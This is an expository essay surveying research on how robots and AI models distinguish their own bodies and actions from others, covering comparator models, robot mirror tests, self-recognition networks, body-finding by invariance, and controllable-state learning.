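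So the brain adjusts the results it expects from its own actions, as Stoytchev's robot did when it learned its delay. A comparator adapted to one delay will attribute the agent's own effects to something else for a while after the delay changes. But Kilteni and colleagues measured how strong and ticklish the touch felt, and did not ask participants whether they had caused it.

### When a match is not enough

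Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019) argue in *A match does not make a sense* that a match between a predicted and an actual sensation isn't enough to produce a sense of agency. Comparing the two shows only whether they are equal, not what caused the sensation, and a sense of agency requires the agent to represent itself as the cause. Their criticism covers researchers who test infants for agency by looking for a match, and roboticists who build this comparison into a robot and say that it has a sense of agency.

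If a raised robot arm loses power, it drops. A good forward model includes gravity, so it predicts the drop from the arm's posture and a command of zero. Because this prediction matches the encoder readings, the comparator attributes the fall to the robot, even though none of the robot's commands caused it.

Requiring a command as well as a match helps with the falling arm but not with coincidences. If a robot starts its arm at noon every day in a factory where a siren also sounds at noon, its forward model will learn to predict the siren from the command, and the prediction will match every day. To find out that it doesn't cause the siren, the robot would have to compare what happens when it moves with what happens when it doesn't, but a comparator checks only the movement that occurred. A language model that checked whether a passage matched what it would have predicted would have the same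 weakness.

Psychologists have other objections to the model. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a 2018 review, reports that it is well supported as a theory of motor control but more doubtful as a theory of agency, because it leaves out cues from outside the motor system and because people can experience agency without sensory feedback. *Sense of Agency for Movements* (Christensen and Grünbaum, 2018) also argues that the model is not a satisfactory account of agency for movements.

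Schreiner and colleagues tested whether agency depends on the prediction at all. In two experiments with 16 people each, participants moved a pen on a graphics tablet to send an invisible cursor to a target, with a cloth hiding their arm. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but sometimes the colour was false. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour. A simpler model, in which agency depends on whether the result matches the goal, disagrees with the comparator when the person misses narrowly:

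| Movement | Colour shown | Agency if it depends on prediction | Agency if it depends on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | green | high | high |
| Hit | red | low | low |
| Near miss | green | low | high |
| Near miss | red | high | low |

In the first experiment, the ratings followed the goal. The data were about 10¹¹⁶ times more probable under the goal model, and the difference the comparator predicted was slightly reversed.

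The large ratio doesn't rule out a comparator whose predictions are too coarse to distinguish a hit from a near miss. In the first experiment, a near miss ended within 40 pixels of the target, and participants couldn't see the cursor. If they couldn't tell that they had missed, a green target would have matched their prediction too. The second experiment therefore allowed larger errors. The question also concerned the target's colour rather than the arm's movement, and people may take more credit for success than for failure.

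The two rules give different answers when somebody else achieves the robot's goal. Suppose a robot reaches for a button and a person presses it first. A goal-based rule attributes the press to the robot, because the button is down, as the robot intended. A comparator can avoid this mistake if its forward model predicts the timing of the press and the contact at the fingertip, because the button went down too early and the fingertip sensed no contact.

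## Finding one's own body in a mirror and among other bodies

A robot can test its effect on a button by checking whether the button went down at the predicted moment. The same kind of check can tell the robot whether a moving shape in its camera image is its own body. Nico used a simple version to classify its reflection by timing alone. Later systems also use the shape's position or posture, which gives them much more to compare.

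### Predicting where the hand will appear

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, stood a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with a seven-jointed arm and a camera in its head, in front of a mirror. The robot waved its hand left and right while a program repeated four steps:

1. Find the largest moving patch in the camera image, its centre, and the directions in which its pixels are moving.
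2. Use a classifier to estimate, from the arm's movement and those directions, the probability that the arm caused the motion.
3. Predict from the joint angles where in the image the hand should be.
4. Compare the prediction with the patch's actual centre and add the result to a running score.

The amount added at each step is

−½ [ eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e + ln det Σ + n ln 2π ] + ln p(contingent).

Here e is the prediction error, Σ describes how large such errors normally are, n is 2 because the image has two dimensions, and p(contingent) is the classifier's probability that the arm caused the motion. An error of one standard deviation lowers the score by 0.5. An error of three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5, so the observation is about 90 times less likely than a perfectly predicted one. If p(contingent) is 0.01, the score falls by another 4.6.

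The program converts the total into a probability of "self" using two constants that the researchers set in advance. Nico's program compared "self" with rival explanations, but this one only measures how well "self" fits, so its result depends heavily on the expected amount of error. Lanillos and colleagues report that these settings were crucial for tolerating the robot's own noise while rejecting other agents.

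When the robot first faced the mirror, it couldn't predict where its hand would appear, and the large error started a learning phase. For up to 20 seconds, it recorded hand positions whenever the classifier labeled the motion as the robot's own, and then trained the prediction network on them. It paused for a random time of up to three seconds between movements to avoid a regular rhythm.

The researchers placed the robot at 10 random positions in front of the mirror and ran the experiment 10 times at each. The robot classified the reflection as itself every time. They then replaced the mirror with a similar robot that made the same movements with its own random pauses. The first robot found no relation between its movements and what it saw, and it classified the other robot as not itself. It also rejected a person who tried to copy it, because small delays and differences lowered the score.

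The researchers acknowledge that the robot would accept a perfectly synchronised partner as itself. They argue that a person would also feel in control of an arm that moved exactly as commanded. That seems true of people, but a robot that plans its movements around the wrong arm will still collide with objects.

The robot also sometimes began to imitate the other agent. It reduces prediction error by moving its arm as well as by updating its estimate of its posture, so its arm sometimes followed the other agent's hand. This could undermine the test, because a robot that follows another agent's hand creates some of the match that it then counts as evidence of "self". In these trials the match was never close enough to cause a mistake.

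The researchers had trained the classifier beforehand to recognise left and right waves, so the robot didn't learn this from the mirror. They argue that it could have learned this earlier by watching its arm directly. The program also handles only one moving patch, so it can determine whether a single moving thing is the robot but can't pick the robot out of a group.

### Picking a body by its posture

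Chen, Gao and colleagues' humanoid had to identify its own body from two figures in view of a fixed external camera. A general-purpose segmentation program, SAM 3, extracted a silhouette of each figure. The team's software centred and rescaled the silhouettes so that a figure's position and size in the image gave little help in identifying the robot. It then compared them with 30 numbers giving the robot's 29 joint angles and the direction it faced.

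One network converts the 30 numbers into a list of 16 numbers, and another converts each silhouette into a list of the same length. The similarity s of a silhouette to the joint readings is the dot product of their two lists. After training, the robot picks the silhouette with the higher similarity.

Nobody tells the networks which silhouette is the robot's. What they can learn from is that one of the two silhouettes in the current frame must match the current joint readings, while silhouettes from another moment usually won't, because the robot will have moved. The method first combines the two silhouettes in a frame, giving each a weight

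α₁ = exp(s₁/τ) ÷ [ exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) ], α₂ = 1 − α₁.

It then uses contrastive learning, training the networks to match each set of joint readings to the combined silhouettes from its own frame rather than those from the other 31 frames in the batch.

Suppose the robot's arm is raised in one frame while a person beside it bends down, and in another frame its arm hangs while the person waves. The network could learn to link "arm raised" to the bending person, but that link would fail in most other frames because the person moves independently of the robot. The link between "arm raised" and a robot silhouette with a raised arm still works in those frames. Giving more weight to the robot's silhouette therefore makes the frames easier to match, so training increases that weight.

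The constant τ sets how strongly the method favors the more similar silhouette. If the two similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, a τ of 0.003 gives the more similar one a weight of about 0.97. A τ of 0.3 gives it only 0.51, so the other silhouette still makes up almost half of the combined picture. In tests, accuracy was 99.7% with a τ of 0.003 and 68.8% with a τ of 0.3.

They trained and tested the method separately on 25,667 real frames of the robot with a person and on 9,000 simulated frames of two identical robots. For comparison they gave the same task, without training, to four vision-language models, which take both images and text as input:

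| Method | Correct beside a person | Correct beside an identical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Their method | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Their method, averaging the two similarities | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |

Guessing would give 50%. Chen, Gao and colleagues conclude that current vision-language models can't connect a set of joint angles to a visible body. The comparison supports a weaker claim, because it sets a network trained on thousands of examples against models that had seen none. GPT-5.5 also did worse than guessing when the robot was shown beside a person, where recognising which figure was a robot should have been enough. That may reflect how the researchers posed the question more than what the model can see.

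The two-robot result is more informative because two identical robots differ only in posture, whereas a network could tell a robot from a person by learning what a robot looks like. The 99.69% accuracy equals the best validation accuracy in the comparison of settings, so the reported result seems to come from the same data used to tune the method. Accuracy was 99.7% with lists of 16 numbers, 93.4% with 32 and 98.6% with 64, which suggests that training is somewhat unstable.

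### What made the choice easy

The segmentation program solved much of the problem by supplying whole bodies, already separated from the room and each other. The robot therefore never had to decide whether its feet, a box in its hands or its shadow belonged to it. If the program had joined the robot's arm to the person beside it, the networks could not have separated them.

One of the two silhouettes was also always the robot's. Chen, Gao and colleagues' method picks the better match even if both are poor, so a robot that had walked out of the picture would still identify one of the silhouettes as its own. The TIAGo program, by contrast, can reject everything it sees but can't choose between two bodies.

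The external camera also helped because it showed the robot's whole body. A camera in the robot's head would usually show only its hands and forearms, and the networks have not learned to match those views. The networks would probably also fail with a mirror, because they learned from direct views. A robot that raised its right arm in front of a mirror would see a figure that seemed to raise its left.

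The identical second robot was an easy test because its posture was unrelated to the first robot's. The researchers made each two-robot example by pairing silhouettes at random from two separate pools of simulated postures. They did not test a second robot that imitates the first.

Because the method judges each frame on its own, it would have to tell an imitator from the robot by their difference in posture at that moment. If a joint turns at 60° per second and the imitator lags by 0.66 seconds, as Stoytchev's did, the two joints are about 40° apart while they move, and posture should separate the robots easily. With a lag of 0.1 seconds the difference is 6°, which a silhouette might not show, and when both robots stop in the same pose there is no difference. Stoytchev's robot could reject a slow imitator because it started late, even if it ended up in the same posture. A method that used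 both posture and timing would catch more imitators than a method that used only one.

### From a chosen silhouette to a body model

The robot uses the silhouettes it selects to train a three-dimensional self-model, which learns from outlines much as Hu and colleagues' single-camera model did. The humanoid version processes the trunk, arms and legs separately before combining them, because a body with 29 joints has far more possible postures than an arm with four.

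The learned body's overlap with the true one collapsed when half of the silhouettes were the other figure's, as mentioned earlier, but Chen, Gao and colleagues also tested smaller shares of wrong silhouettes:

| Share of silhouettes that were the robot's | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

The overlap was also 0.902 with the silhouettes the robot picked for itself. Small amounts of error do little harm. At 90%, the model keeps the body's main shape but adds faint "ghost" parts where the other figure stood.

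The sudden fall between 60% and 50% probably comes from the training and scoring methods. The training minimises squared error, so in a place that the silhouettes cover 60% of the time, the best prediction is about 0.6. The overlap score counts a place as body if the prediction is above 0.5. The robot's body would therefore stay just above that threshold at 60% and disappear at 50%, when the silhouettes show each figure equally often. The researchers swapped silhouettes at random, but a real robot's mistakes would cluster in the postures where the two figures look alike, and the model might learn those postures wrongly even if the overall error rate were low.

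The main theoretical claim is that a robot can learn to pick itself out before it has a model of its shape. Chen, Gao and colleagues point out that children also distinguish themselves from others perceptually before they have detailed representations of their bodies.

The experiment supports this order only in a limited sense. A network that can pick which of two silhouettes fits a set of joint angles has already learned something about how the body's outline changes with posture. This is a rough body model, but a planner couldn't use it to locate the elbow. The robot learns this rough model and which silhouette is its own at the same time, and the detailed three-dimensional model comes afterwards. The result is still useful because the rough model needs no labels or description file.

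Using the detailed model, the robot reached for a small lamp that a person placed at different spots on a table. Its hand came within 10 cm, the distance at which the lamp could switch on, in 44 of 50 trials. The robot also reached through a 20 cm wide hole in a board in 10 of 14 settings.

### Touching the mark

In the classic mirror test, the subject has to recognise its reflection and find a mark on its own face. In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) split the test into three stages: identifying oneself in the mirror, noticing the mark, and reaching for it. They then built a version for the Nao, a small humanoid robot.

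Their main contribution concerns noticing the mark. The robot looks at its reflection while moving its head slightly, and a network learns to predict the image of its face from the two angles of its neck. For each pixel, the program also records how large the prediction error usually is (μ) and how much it varies (σ²). When the robot later sees a marked face, the program gives each pixel the score

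(|I − Î| − μ) ÷ σ²,

where I is the actual brightness and Î the predicted one. Suppose a pixel on the cheek and one on the eye are both off by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cheek is usually off by 0.02 with a variance of 0.0004, so it scores 500. The eye catches the light and is usually off by 0.10 with a variance of 0.01, so it scores only 12. Without this correction, the program flagged many parts of an unmarked face and failed to pick out the mark properly.

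The team trained the network on 800 images from a real mirror and then stuck coloured notes on the robot's face. The robot found them and reached for them, and so did a second Nao with a very different face after its own training. But several steps came from the researchers:

| Step | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Deciding that the reflection is itself | Assumed |
| Finding the head in the image | Software, using a sample picture of a robot's head |
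| Predicting the unmarked face | Learned from the mirror |
| Noticing the mark | Calculated from the prediction error |
| Deciding to touch the mark | Programmed |
| Reaching for it | Learned from poses that the researchers set by hand |

For the last step, the researchers moved the robot's arm and head so that it touched marks at various places on its face. A small network learned to convert a mark's position in the mirror image into five joint angles. The robot does not compute the mark's position in space. The mirror stood at a fixed distance, so moving it would probably make the robot miss.

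The first step in that table is the most important. If the researchers replaced the mirror with an identical Nao that held its head at the same angle and had a note on its cheek, the program would find the same unexpected patch and send the robot's hand to its own clean face. Hoffmann and colleagues raise the same problem about animals. An animal might take its reflection for another animal with a mark on its face and check its own face in response, which they say should not count as a pass.

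### What a passed mirror test shows

Gallup designed his 1970 experiment to exclude explanations of that kind. *Mirror self-recognition* (Anderson and Gallup, 2015) reports that he gave chimpanzees and macaque monkeys a mirror for 10 days. He then anaesthetised them and put odourless dye on a brow ridge and the opposite ear, where they could neither see nor feel it. After waking, none of the animals touched the marks while the mirror was absent. When he brought it back, the chimpanzees guided their fingers to the marks by watching their reflections, and often sniffed their fingers afterwards. The monkeys ignored the marks.

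Gallup concluded that the chimpanzees understood that they were looking at themselves. Anderson and Gallup argue that this ability comes from an underlying sense of self that also makes empathy and taking another's perspective possible. Besides the mark test, they cite the chimpanzees' earlier behavior. Without any training, the chimpanzees had begun to use the mirror to look inside their mouths and at other parts of their bodies that they couldn't normally see.

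The psychologist Robert Mitchell offered a less demanding explanation, which Hoffmann and colleagues summarise. In this account, an animal is likely to pass the mirror test if it can match how its posture feels with how it looks (kinesthetic-visual matching) and grasps that a mirror shows an accurate, simultaneous picture of whatever is in front of it. The animal doesn't need to think of itself as having a mind. Mitchell also proposed a more demanding account, in which the animal reasons that the hand in the mirror is its own, that the hand is attached to its body, and that the rest of the figure must be its body.

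The TIAGo and the humanoid both do something like kinesthetic-visual matching, which shows that this matching is possible without a general concept of self. Neither robot understands what a mirror is. The TIAGo learned where its hand appears in the image, and it would have learned the same relation from a live video of itself on a screen.

The dispute sharpened when researchers trained monkeys to pass the mirror test. Chang and colleagues (2015) shone an irritating laser on the faces of rhesus monkeys in front of a mirror and rewarded them for touching the spot, in thousands of trials spread over as many as 38 days. The monkeys later touched marks they saw in the mirror. Anderson and Gallup call this "a trained simulation of self-recognition" and compare it to coaching someone on the answers to an intelligence test. They add that the monkeys also touched laser spots on the cage wall, which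 suggests they had learned to touch spots wherever they saw them.

*Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (2010) describes behaviour that is harder to dismiss as training. A monkey with a head implant held a mirror at the right angle with one hand while grooming around the implant with the other, then smelled and looked at its fingers. It showed no sign of treating the reflection as another animal. Anderson and Gallup insist that in a valid mark test the animal must not already know about the mark, and a monkey can presumably feel an implant. This objection rules out the behaviour as a mark test, but it doesn't explain why the monkey would use a mirror to groom unless it had some idea whose head it was looking at.

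Anderson and Gallup extend their objection to work on robots, including Gold and Scassellati's. They argue that programming a robot to go through the movements of self-recognition bypasses whatever produces those movements in apes, so similar behaviour is no evidence of a similar mechanism. Lanillos and colleagues largely accept this. They claim only to have built the sensorimotor part of self-recognition, and say that robots can't yet pass the original test as animals do.

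The objection is right about the Nao, whose designers assumed what the test is supposed to reveal. But it also weakens mark-touching as evidence of a sense of self in any species, including chimpanzees, because a machine without self-recognition can touch the mark too. Gallup's case then depends on the untrained exploration and on how well the ability lasts. When researchers retested 12 chimpanzees after eight years, 67% reacted as they had before.

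A better test would require a machine to use the mirror for a task its designers hadn't prepared it for. Anderson and Gallup suggest such a test for the trained monkeys, based on a 1985 experiment in which chimpanzees found hidden food behind a barrier by watching their own hand in a mirror. Rhesus monkeys failed and threatened the hand. The TIAGo might manage part of this task, since its controller steers the hand towards chosen places in the image. The Nao could not, because it learned to reach only for its face.

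Researchers have begun to give mirror tasks to vision-language models not trained for them. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) had eight models control a simulated body whose colour they could see only in an unlabelled mirror, and asked each to walk to the cube of the same colour. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose correctly 90% of the time. Without the mirror, it had no way to see its colour, but it still named one for itself in every run and chose the correct cube 52% of the time. Some of the 90% may therefore have come from guessing or from cues that the researchers hadn't noticed. When they kept the mirror but told the model the wrong colour for its body, it succeeded 14% of the time.

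The agents could tell which reflection was theirs only by moving and seeing which one moved with them. With up to six other agents in the room, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 71%. Ziliotto and colleagues report that models usually looked in the mirror before deciding, but the weaker ones often failed to use what they saw.

*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original test by asking 18 models to steer a simulated hand to a mark on their own body. The best model succeeded 17% of the time, random movements 1.5% of the time, and people every time. In some versions, the models weren't told that there was a mirror or that the mark was on their body. A model that recognised its body could still fail because it was bad at steering a hand through a reversed image. A monkey may likewise fail the mark test for some other reason, such as a lack of interest in marks. To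 check for this, experimenters also put a mark on the animal's wrist, where it can see the mark directly. Gorillas in one study examined the wrist mark eagerly and ignored the one on their brow.

A robot that has recognised its reflection must also avoid treating the reflection as a place it can reach. *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (2025) tests this in simulation by requiring the agent to find both its body and its reflection. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues added mirrors to eight manipulation tasks in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), the success rates of five ordinary robot policies fell by between 10.8 and 56.7 percentage points on average. Some robots reached for objects in the mirror.

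A mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests for two of the policies with non-reflective panels of the same size. With two mirrors on the table, one policy failed in 42 of 120 matched pairs where it succeeded with the panels, and the reverse happened in 3 pairs. The mirrors reduced performance least for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that controlled the robot through software tools. It also touched the upright mirrors more often than any other policy, in 85% of the trials with two mirrors.

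## The self as what stays constant while tasks and surroundings change

A robot might also find its body by looking for whatever stays the same while everything else changes. Its arm, unlike its reflection in a mirror, goes with it into every room. In *Is it my body?*, Yoshikawa, Tsuji and colleagues (2004) used this kind of constancy to extract a robot's body from sensor data not labelled as body or background.

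### The same posture, the same view

Yoshikawa (2005) describes the method in full in *Subjective Robot Imitation by Finding Invariance*. If a robot turns its head to a certain angle and sees its forearm, it will see the forearm again whenever it returns to that posture, wherever the robot is. If it sees a wall instead, it may see a door or a person next time. So the program measures how much the view varies each time the robot returns to the same posture.

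Yoshikawa's robot had two cameras on a head that could pan and tilt, an arm with four joints, and a mobile base. It turned its head at random while it moved around, and for each head posture the program recorded the average and the variance of what appeared at the centre of the image. Suppose that on three visits to one posture a pixel's brightness is 118, 120 and 122, and on three visits to another it is 40, 120 and 200. The average is 120 for both, but the variance is about 2.7 for the first posture and about 4,270 for the second, so the robot is probably looking at its own body in the first.

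Nobody has to choose the cut-off between low and high variance. The program puts the variances on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that they come from a mixture of two bell curves, one for the body (b) and one for the environment (e):

p(z) = w_b N(z; μ_b, Σ_b) + w_e N(z; μ_e, Σ_e).

Here z lists the variances for one posture, with one entry for each kind of visual data. N is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the weights w_b and w_e add up to 1. The program starts with a guess at the two curves, calculates the probability that each posture belongs to each curve, refits the curves using those probabilities, and repeats until the curves stop changing. It classifies a posture as a view of the body if the low-variance curve fits it better.

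To make the task harder, Yoshikawa covered one part of the arm with a fine pattern and another with a coarse one:

| Visual data | What the program found |
|---|---|
| Brightness pattern | The coarse part of the arm, but not the fine part |
| Disparity (the shift between the two cameras' images) | The fine part, but not the coarse part |
| Brightness and disparity | Nearly all of both |
| Colour alone, or edge direction alone | More of the surroundings mistaken for the body |
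| All four | About as much of the body as brightness and disparity, or slightly more |

A tiny error in the head's position shifts the image of a fine pattern enough to change the brightness at a given pixel. Disparity is less reliable where fine detail is missing, because the software needs that detail to match one camera's image to the other's. *Body Finding based on the Invariance in Multiple Sensory Data* (Yoshikawa, Hosoda and colleagues, 2005) argues for combining several kinds of data because any single kind is noisy and ambiguous.

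A second robot, with an infant-like body and a camera in place of its head, found most of its body but also counted some of its surroundings as part of it. Yoshikawa judged these results by comparing pictures, so there is no error rate to compare with other methods. For the first robot, the comparison was with an outline that the experimenter had made. He also reported the first robot's results for only one arm posture. If each joint had ten positions, the head's two axes would give 100 postures to revisit, and adding the arm's four joints would give a million.

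Yoshikawa's main argument for using constancy instead of movement is that the robot can turn its head without knowing in advance which motors move its camera. Nico would have needed to know this. A robot that looks for whatever moves on command also can't find the trunk or legs that carry the camera. Constancy can find parts that never move, including the arm's base, which several of the earlier methods missed. It also helps with the perfect imitator, which every test based on timing failed to rule out. Once the robot drives into another room without its twin, the view that used to contain the twin changes.

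However, the surroundings have to vary. A robot arm bolted to a bench would count the bench as part of itself, and a robot that only ever drove over the same grey floor might count the floor. Changing light could make the robot's own arm look too variable to include. A held stick would count as body if it stayed in the gripper throughout the recording, but probably not if the robot kept picking it up and putting it down. This is a sensible answer to a disputed case, though it depends on what happened during the recording. Yoshikawa also points out that the program only judges whether the robot is currently looking at itself, which isn't enough for most tasks.

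### Neurons that survive a change of task

In March 2026, Adidev Jhunjhunwala, Judah Goldfeder and Hod Lipson looked for what stays constant inside a robot's controller. They reasoned that because the self is the most persistent part of a person's experience, the self in a neural network should be the part that changes least while the network learns new skills.

A simulated four-legged robot with eight motors learned by trial and error to walk forwards on flat ground, then to "wiggle" (turn about its vertical axis), then to "bob" (push its trunk upwards). It went through this sequence for 50 cycles. Its policy was a network with 48 inputs, two hidden layers of 150 neurons each, and eight outputs. Each task had its own reward formula, and training moved to the next task when the reward levelled off. The network kept its weights between tasks. The whole procedure was run 10 times.

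To find out which neurons had changed, the team compared the networks in four steps:

1. Run every network on the same collection of recorded robot states and measure each neuron's activity, so that differences come from the networks and not from the situations they happened to meet.
2. Link any two neurons in a layer whose activity has a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, ignoring the sign. Neurons joined by a chain of links form a group.
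3. Pair each neuron before a change of task with a counterpart after it, choosing the pairs that give the best match overall. This is necessary because one neuron may take over another's role.
4. Score each neuron's persistence from the similarity of its activity before and after, averaged with the similarity of its relations to the other neurons.

The team called the largest group in each layer the "self" subnetwork and pooled the other neurons as the "task" subnetwork. They calculated each neuron's change as 100 × (1 − persistence), so a persistence of 0.9 means a 10% change. Over 916 task switches after the fifteenth cycle, the task neurons changed by an average of 16.9 percentage points more than the self neurons, with a standard deviation of 3.1.

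Jhunjhunwala and colleagues calculate that the probability of such a gap arising by chance is about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶. They warn against taking this number literally, because the 916 changes came from only 10 runs and neighbouring cycles are not independent. The small spread is better evidence that the gap is real.

As a control, they trained robots on a single task with the same schedule of phases. The first hidden layer of these networks had little or no gap. The second sometimes had one, but it was much smaller. Repeated training alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the full effect.

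Group size could still explain some of this result. A neuron in a large group has many near-duplicates, so step 3 can usually find it a good partner even if it has changed a lot. For a neuron with an unusual role, step 3 has to find the one neuron that took over that role. The control doesn't rule this out, because the single-task networks didn't form an equally clean large group in the first layer. Comparing the self neurons with task groups of the same size and internal similarity would be a fairer test.

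### Freezing and damaging the group

The team also tested whether the persistent group matters to the robot's performance. Before a network learned a new task, they froze the incoming weights of a fixed number of neurons in either the self subnetwork or the task subnetwork. They compared each pair of runs over an evaluation window from 100 million to 500 million training steps. Across 594 matched pairs, robots with frozen self neurons did better than those with frozen task neurons, with a median advantage that the team gives as 1.6% of the window. In the other test, they replaced the chosen neurons' learned weights with random ones of a similar scale. Replacing the weights of task neurons did less harm than replacing those of self neurons, with a median advantage of 0.6% of the window across 504 pairs.

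Both effects are in the expected direction but small. When the team resampled the data, the direction held in 92.7% of samples for freezing and 91.3% for damage, just short of the usual standard of 95%. A second analysis, which ranked the runs within each type of change, gave much stronger support. The freezing result shows that a robot loses less when it can't revise its self neurons than when it can't revise its task neurons, but this would be true of any part that the new task didn't need to change.

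The gap in persistence also appeared in other simulated robots. On a six-legged robot with 18 motors, it was larger in the second layer instead of the first, and the team had to lower the similarity threshold from 0.70 to 0.55 to get sensible groups. A robot arm learned sets of three to five tasks, such as hammering, closing a tap and unplugging a peg. With a threshold of 0.9, its largest group again persisted more than the rest. Choosing a new threshold for each robot gives the researchers some freedom to influence the result, although on the four-legged robot the gap stayed clear over a wide range of thresholds and collapsed only when the threshold reached about 0.95.

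The team built a physical four-legged robot, but it only replayed joint angles recorded in simulation, so all the evidence about persistence comes from simulated bodies.

### Does the persistent part encode the body?

The case for calling this group a self depends on an argument with three premises:

1. The body is the only thing that all the tasks have in common.
2. Part of the network stays much the same from task to task.
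3. A part that stays the same encodes whatever the tasks have in common.

If all three hold, the persistent part encodes the body. The experiments mostly support premise 2, apart from the worry about group size.

Premise 1 is false for these experiments because the robot's body was not the only thing that stayed constant. Gravity, friction, the flat ground, the simulator and the order of the network's 48 inputs were the same in every phase. The rewards also overlapped, since wiggling and bobbing both carried penalties for jerky commands and sideways drift, and the walking reward penalised large or rapidly changing torques. A group of neurons that kept the robot's movements smooth would have been useful in every phase, but it would be odd to call smoothness the robot's self. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues used the simulator's default settings so that nobody could attribute the result to a finely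 tuned environment. But because the environment never changed, the network's persistent part could describe the environment. Yoshikawa had kept the robot's surroundings changing for this reason.

Premise 3 is also doubtful, because something can persist merely because nothing pushes it to change, as a language model's weights persist from one conversation to the next. A part can also contribute to skilled movement without describing the body that moves. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that connected the mapped nervous system of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. An artificial network learned to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the combination walked very realistically. The worm's wiring helped control the movement throughout, yet it evolved for an animal without legs. The comparison is imperfect because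 the researchers chose the worm's wiring, whereas the persistent group in the robots formed during training and could adapt to the body.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues reply, in effect, that neurons which are active together in every behaviour can't be encoding the output for any one behaviour, and are likely to be coordinating a stable, body-centred representation of the robot's state and dynamics. The first claim is reasonable, but it leaves a general motor skill as plausible as a body model. They also argue that the finding isn't specific to one body or kind of control, because the same pattern appears in three different robots. That would be equally true if every network had learned a core set of general skills. They grant that activity patterns don't capture everything a neuron does, and they suggest more targeted interventions.

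Better decoding of the existing networks wouldn't settle the matter. Each robot had only one body, and by the formula for mutual information, a quantity that never varies shares zero bits with anything. The experimenters would have to vary the body, and separately vary the things they want to rule out:

| Change | If the group encodes the body | If it encodes gravity and the ground | If it encodes a general movement skill |
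|---|---|---|---|
| Longer legs, same tasks and ground | Changes | Mostly stays | Mostly stays |
| Half the gravity, same body and tasks | Mostly stays | Changes | Mostly stays |
| Holding a pose instead of moving, same body and ground | Mostly stays | Mostly stays | Changes |

These predictions are less clear-cut than they appear in the table, because the torque needed to lift a leg depends on its mass, its length and gravity together. A group that encoded the body might therefore also have to change in half gravity. A more direct test would be to copy the persistent group into a fresh network, freeze it, and train that network with either the old body in new physics or a new body in the old physics. If the group encodes the body, it should help much more with the old body. The team already has the freezing procedure this would require, and names robots whose bodies are repaired, extended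 or rearranged as a next step.

That step would also expose a problem with defining the self as what stays constant. If a robot kept one job while engineers repeatedly changed its body, the most stable part of its network would presumably be the part that encoded the job. By the team's criterion, that part would be the self, and the part that tracked the body would be the task.

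## Learning which parts of a situation respond to one's actions

An agent can look for what its actions change instead of what stays the same. Most work on this comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Researchers usually want the agent to ignore whatever it can't affect so that it learns faster, and few set out to find a self. But separating what responds to an agent from what doesn't is one way to mark the agent's boundary.

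The formal version divides the state of the world into two parts. The controllable state c is the part whose future depends on the agent's actions, and the exogenous state e is the part that changes without regard to them. At each step,

c(t+1) = T(c(t), a(t)), e(t+1) ~ P(e(t+1) | e(t)), x(t) = q(c(t), e(t)).

Here a is the action, x is what the agent observes, and ~ marks a random draw. The next value of c depends only on its current value and the action, and the next value of e depends only on its current value. For a robot arm in front of a television, c is the arm's position and e is whatever is on the screen. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) defines the two parts this way, with c predictable and e random. The agent receives only x, such as an image, so it has to learn an encoder f that converts x into c.

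*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) credits this model to Efroni and colleagues (2022). The model assumes that each observation could have come from only one pair of c and e, so the image always shows enough to determine where the arm is. Real cameras often violate this assumption. *CF-JEPA* (2026), a method that plans with only the controllable part, copes with background clutter but, according to the paper, not with something that blocks the view of the task.

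### Working backwards to the action

A forward model that predicts the whole image would have to predict the television programme as well as the arm. Predicting only the encoder's output f(x) avoids this but allows a trivial solution, in which f gives the same output for every image. The next output is then perfectly predictable, but the encoder is useless.

An inverse model works in the other direction. It takes the encoded observations from before and after an action and predicts which action the agent took:

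â(t) = h(f(x(t)), f(x(t+1))).

An encoder with a constant output now does badly because the inverse model can't distinguish between actions. The television doesn't help predict the action, so there is no benefit to encoding it.

In *Investigating contingency awareness using Atari 2600 games* (2012), Bellemare, Veness and Bowling studied contingency awareness, which here means recognising which parts of the next screen the player controls. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a learned model to locate the parts of the screen that the agent controls. This helped the agent explore games that rarely give rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

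*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), by Pathak and colleagues, gives an agent an extra reward when a forward model fails to predict the encoded result of its action. If the forward model predicted raw images, the agent could keep getting this reward by watching something random. The paper instead trains the encoder with an inverse model, which doesn't push it to represent things that the agent's actions don't influence, so random changes in the background produce no extra reward.

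### Why one step is not enough

An inverse model that looks only one step ahead can identify every action correctly even if its encoder gives distant places the same code. Suppose an agent on a long line of numbered positions can move left, stay, or move right, and the encoder keeps only the remainder when the position is divided by 3. Moving right raises the remainder by 1, wrapping from 2 back to 0. Moving left lowers it by 1, and staying leaves it unchanged. The inverse model can therefore recover every action, but positions 0, 3, 6 and 9 all have the same code. An agent using this code couldn't plan a route from 0 to 9, because the start and the goal would look identical to it.

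Adding a forward model to the training doesn't expose the mistake, since the current remainder and the action determine the next remainder exactly.

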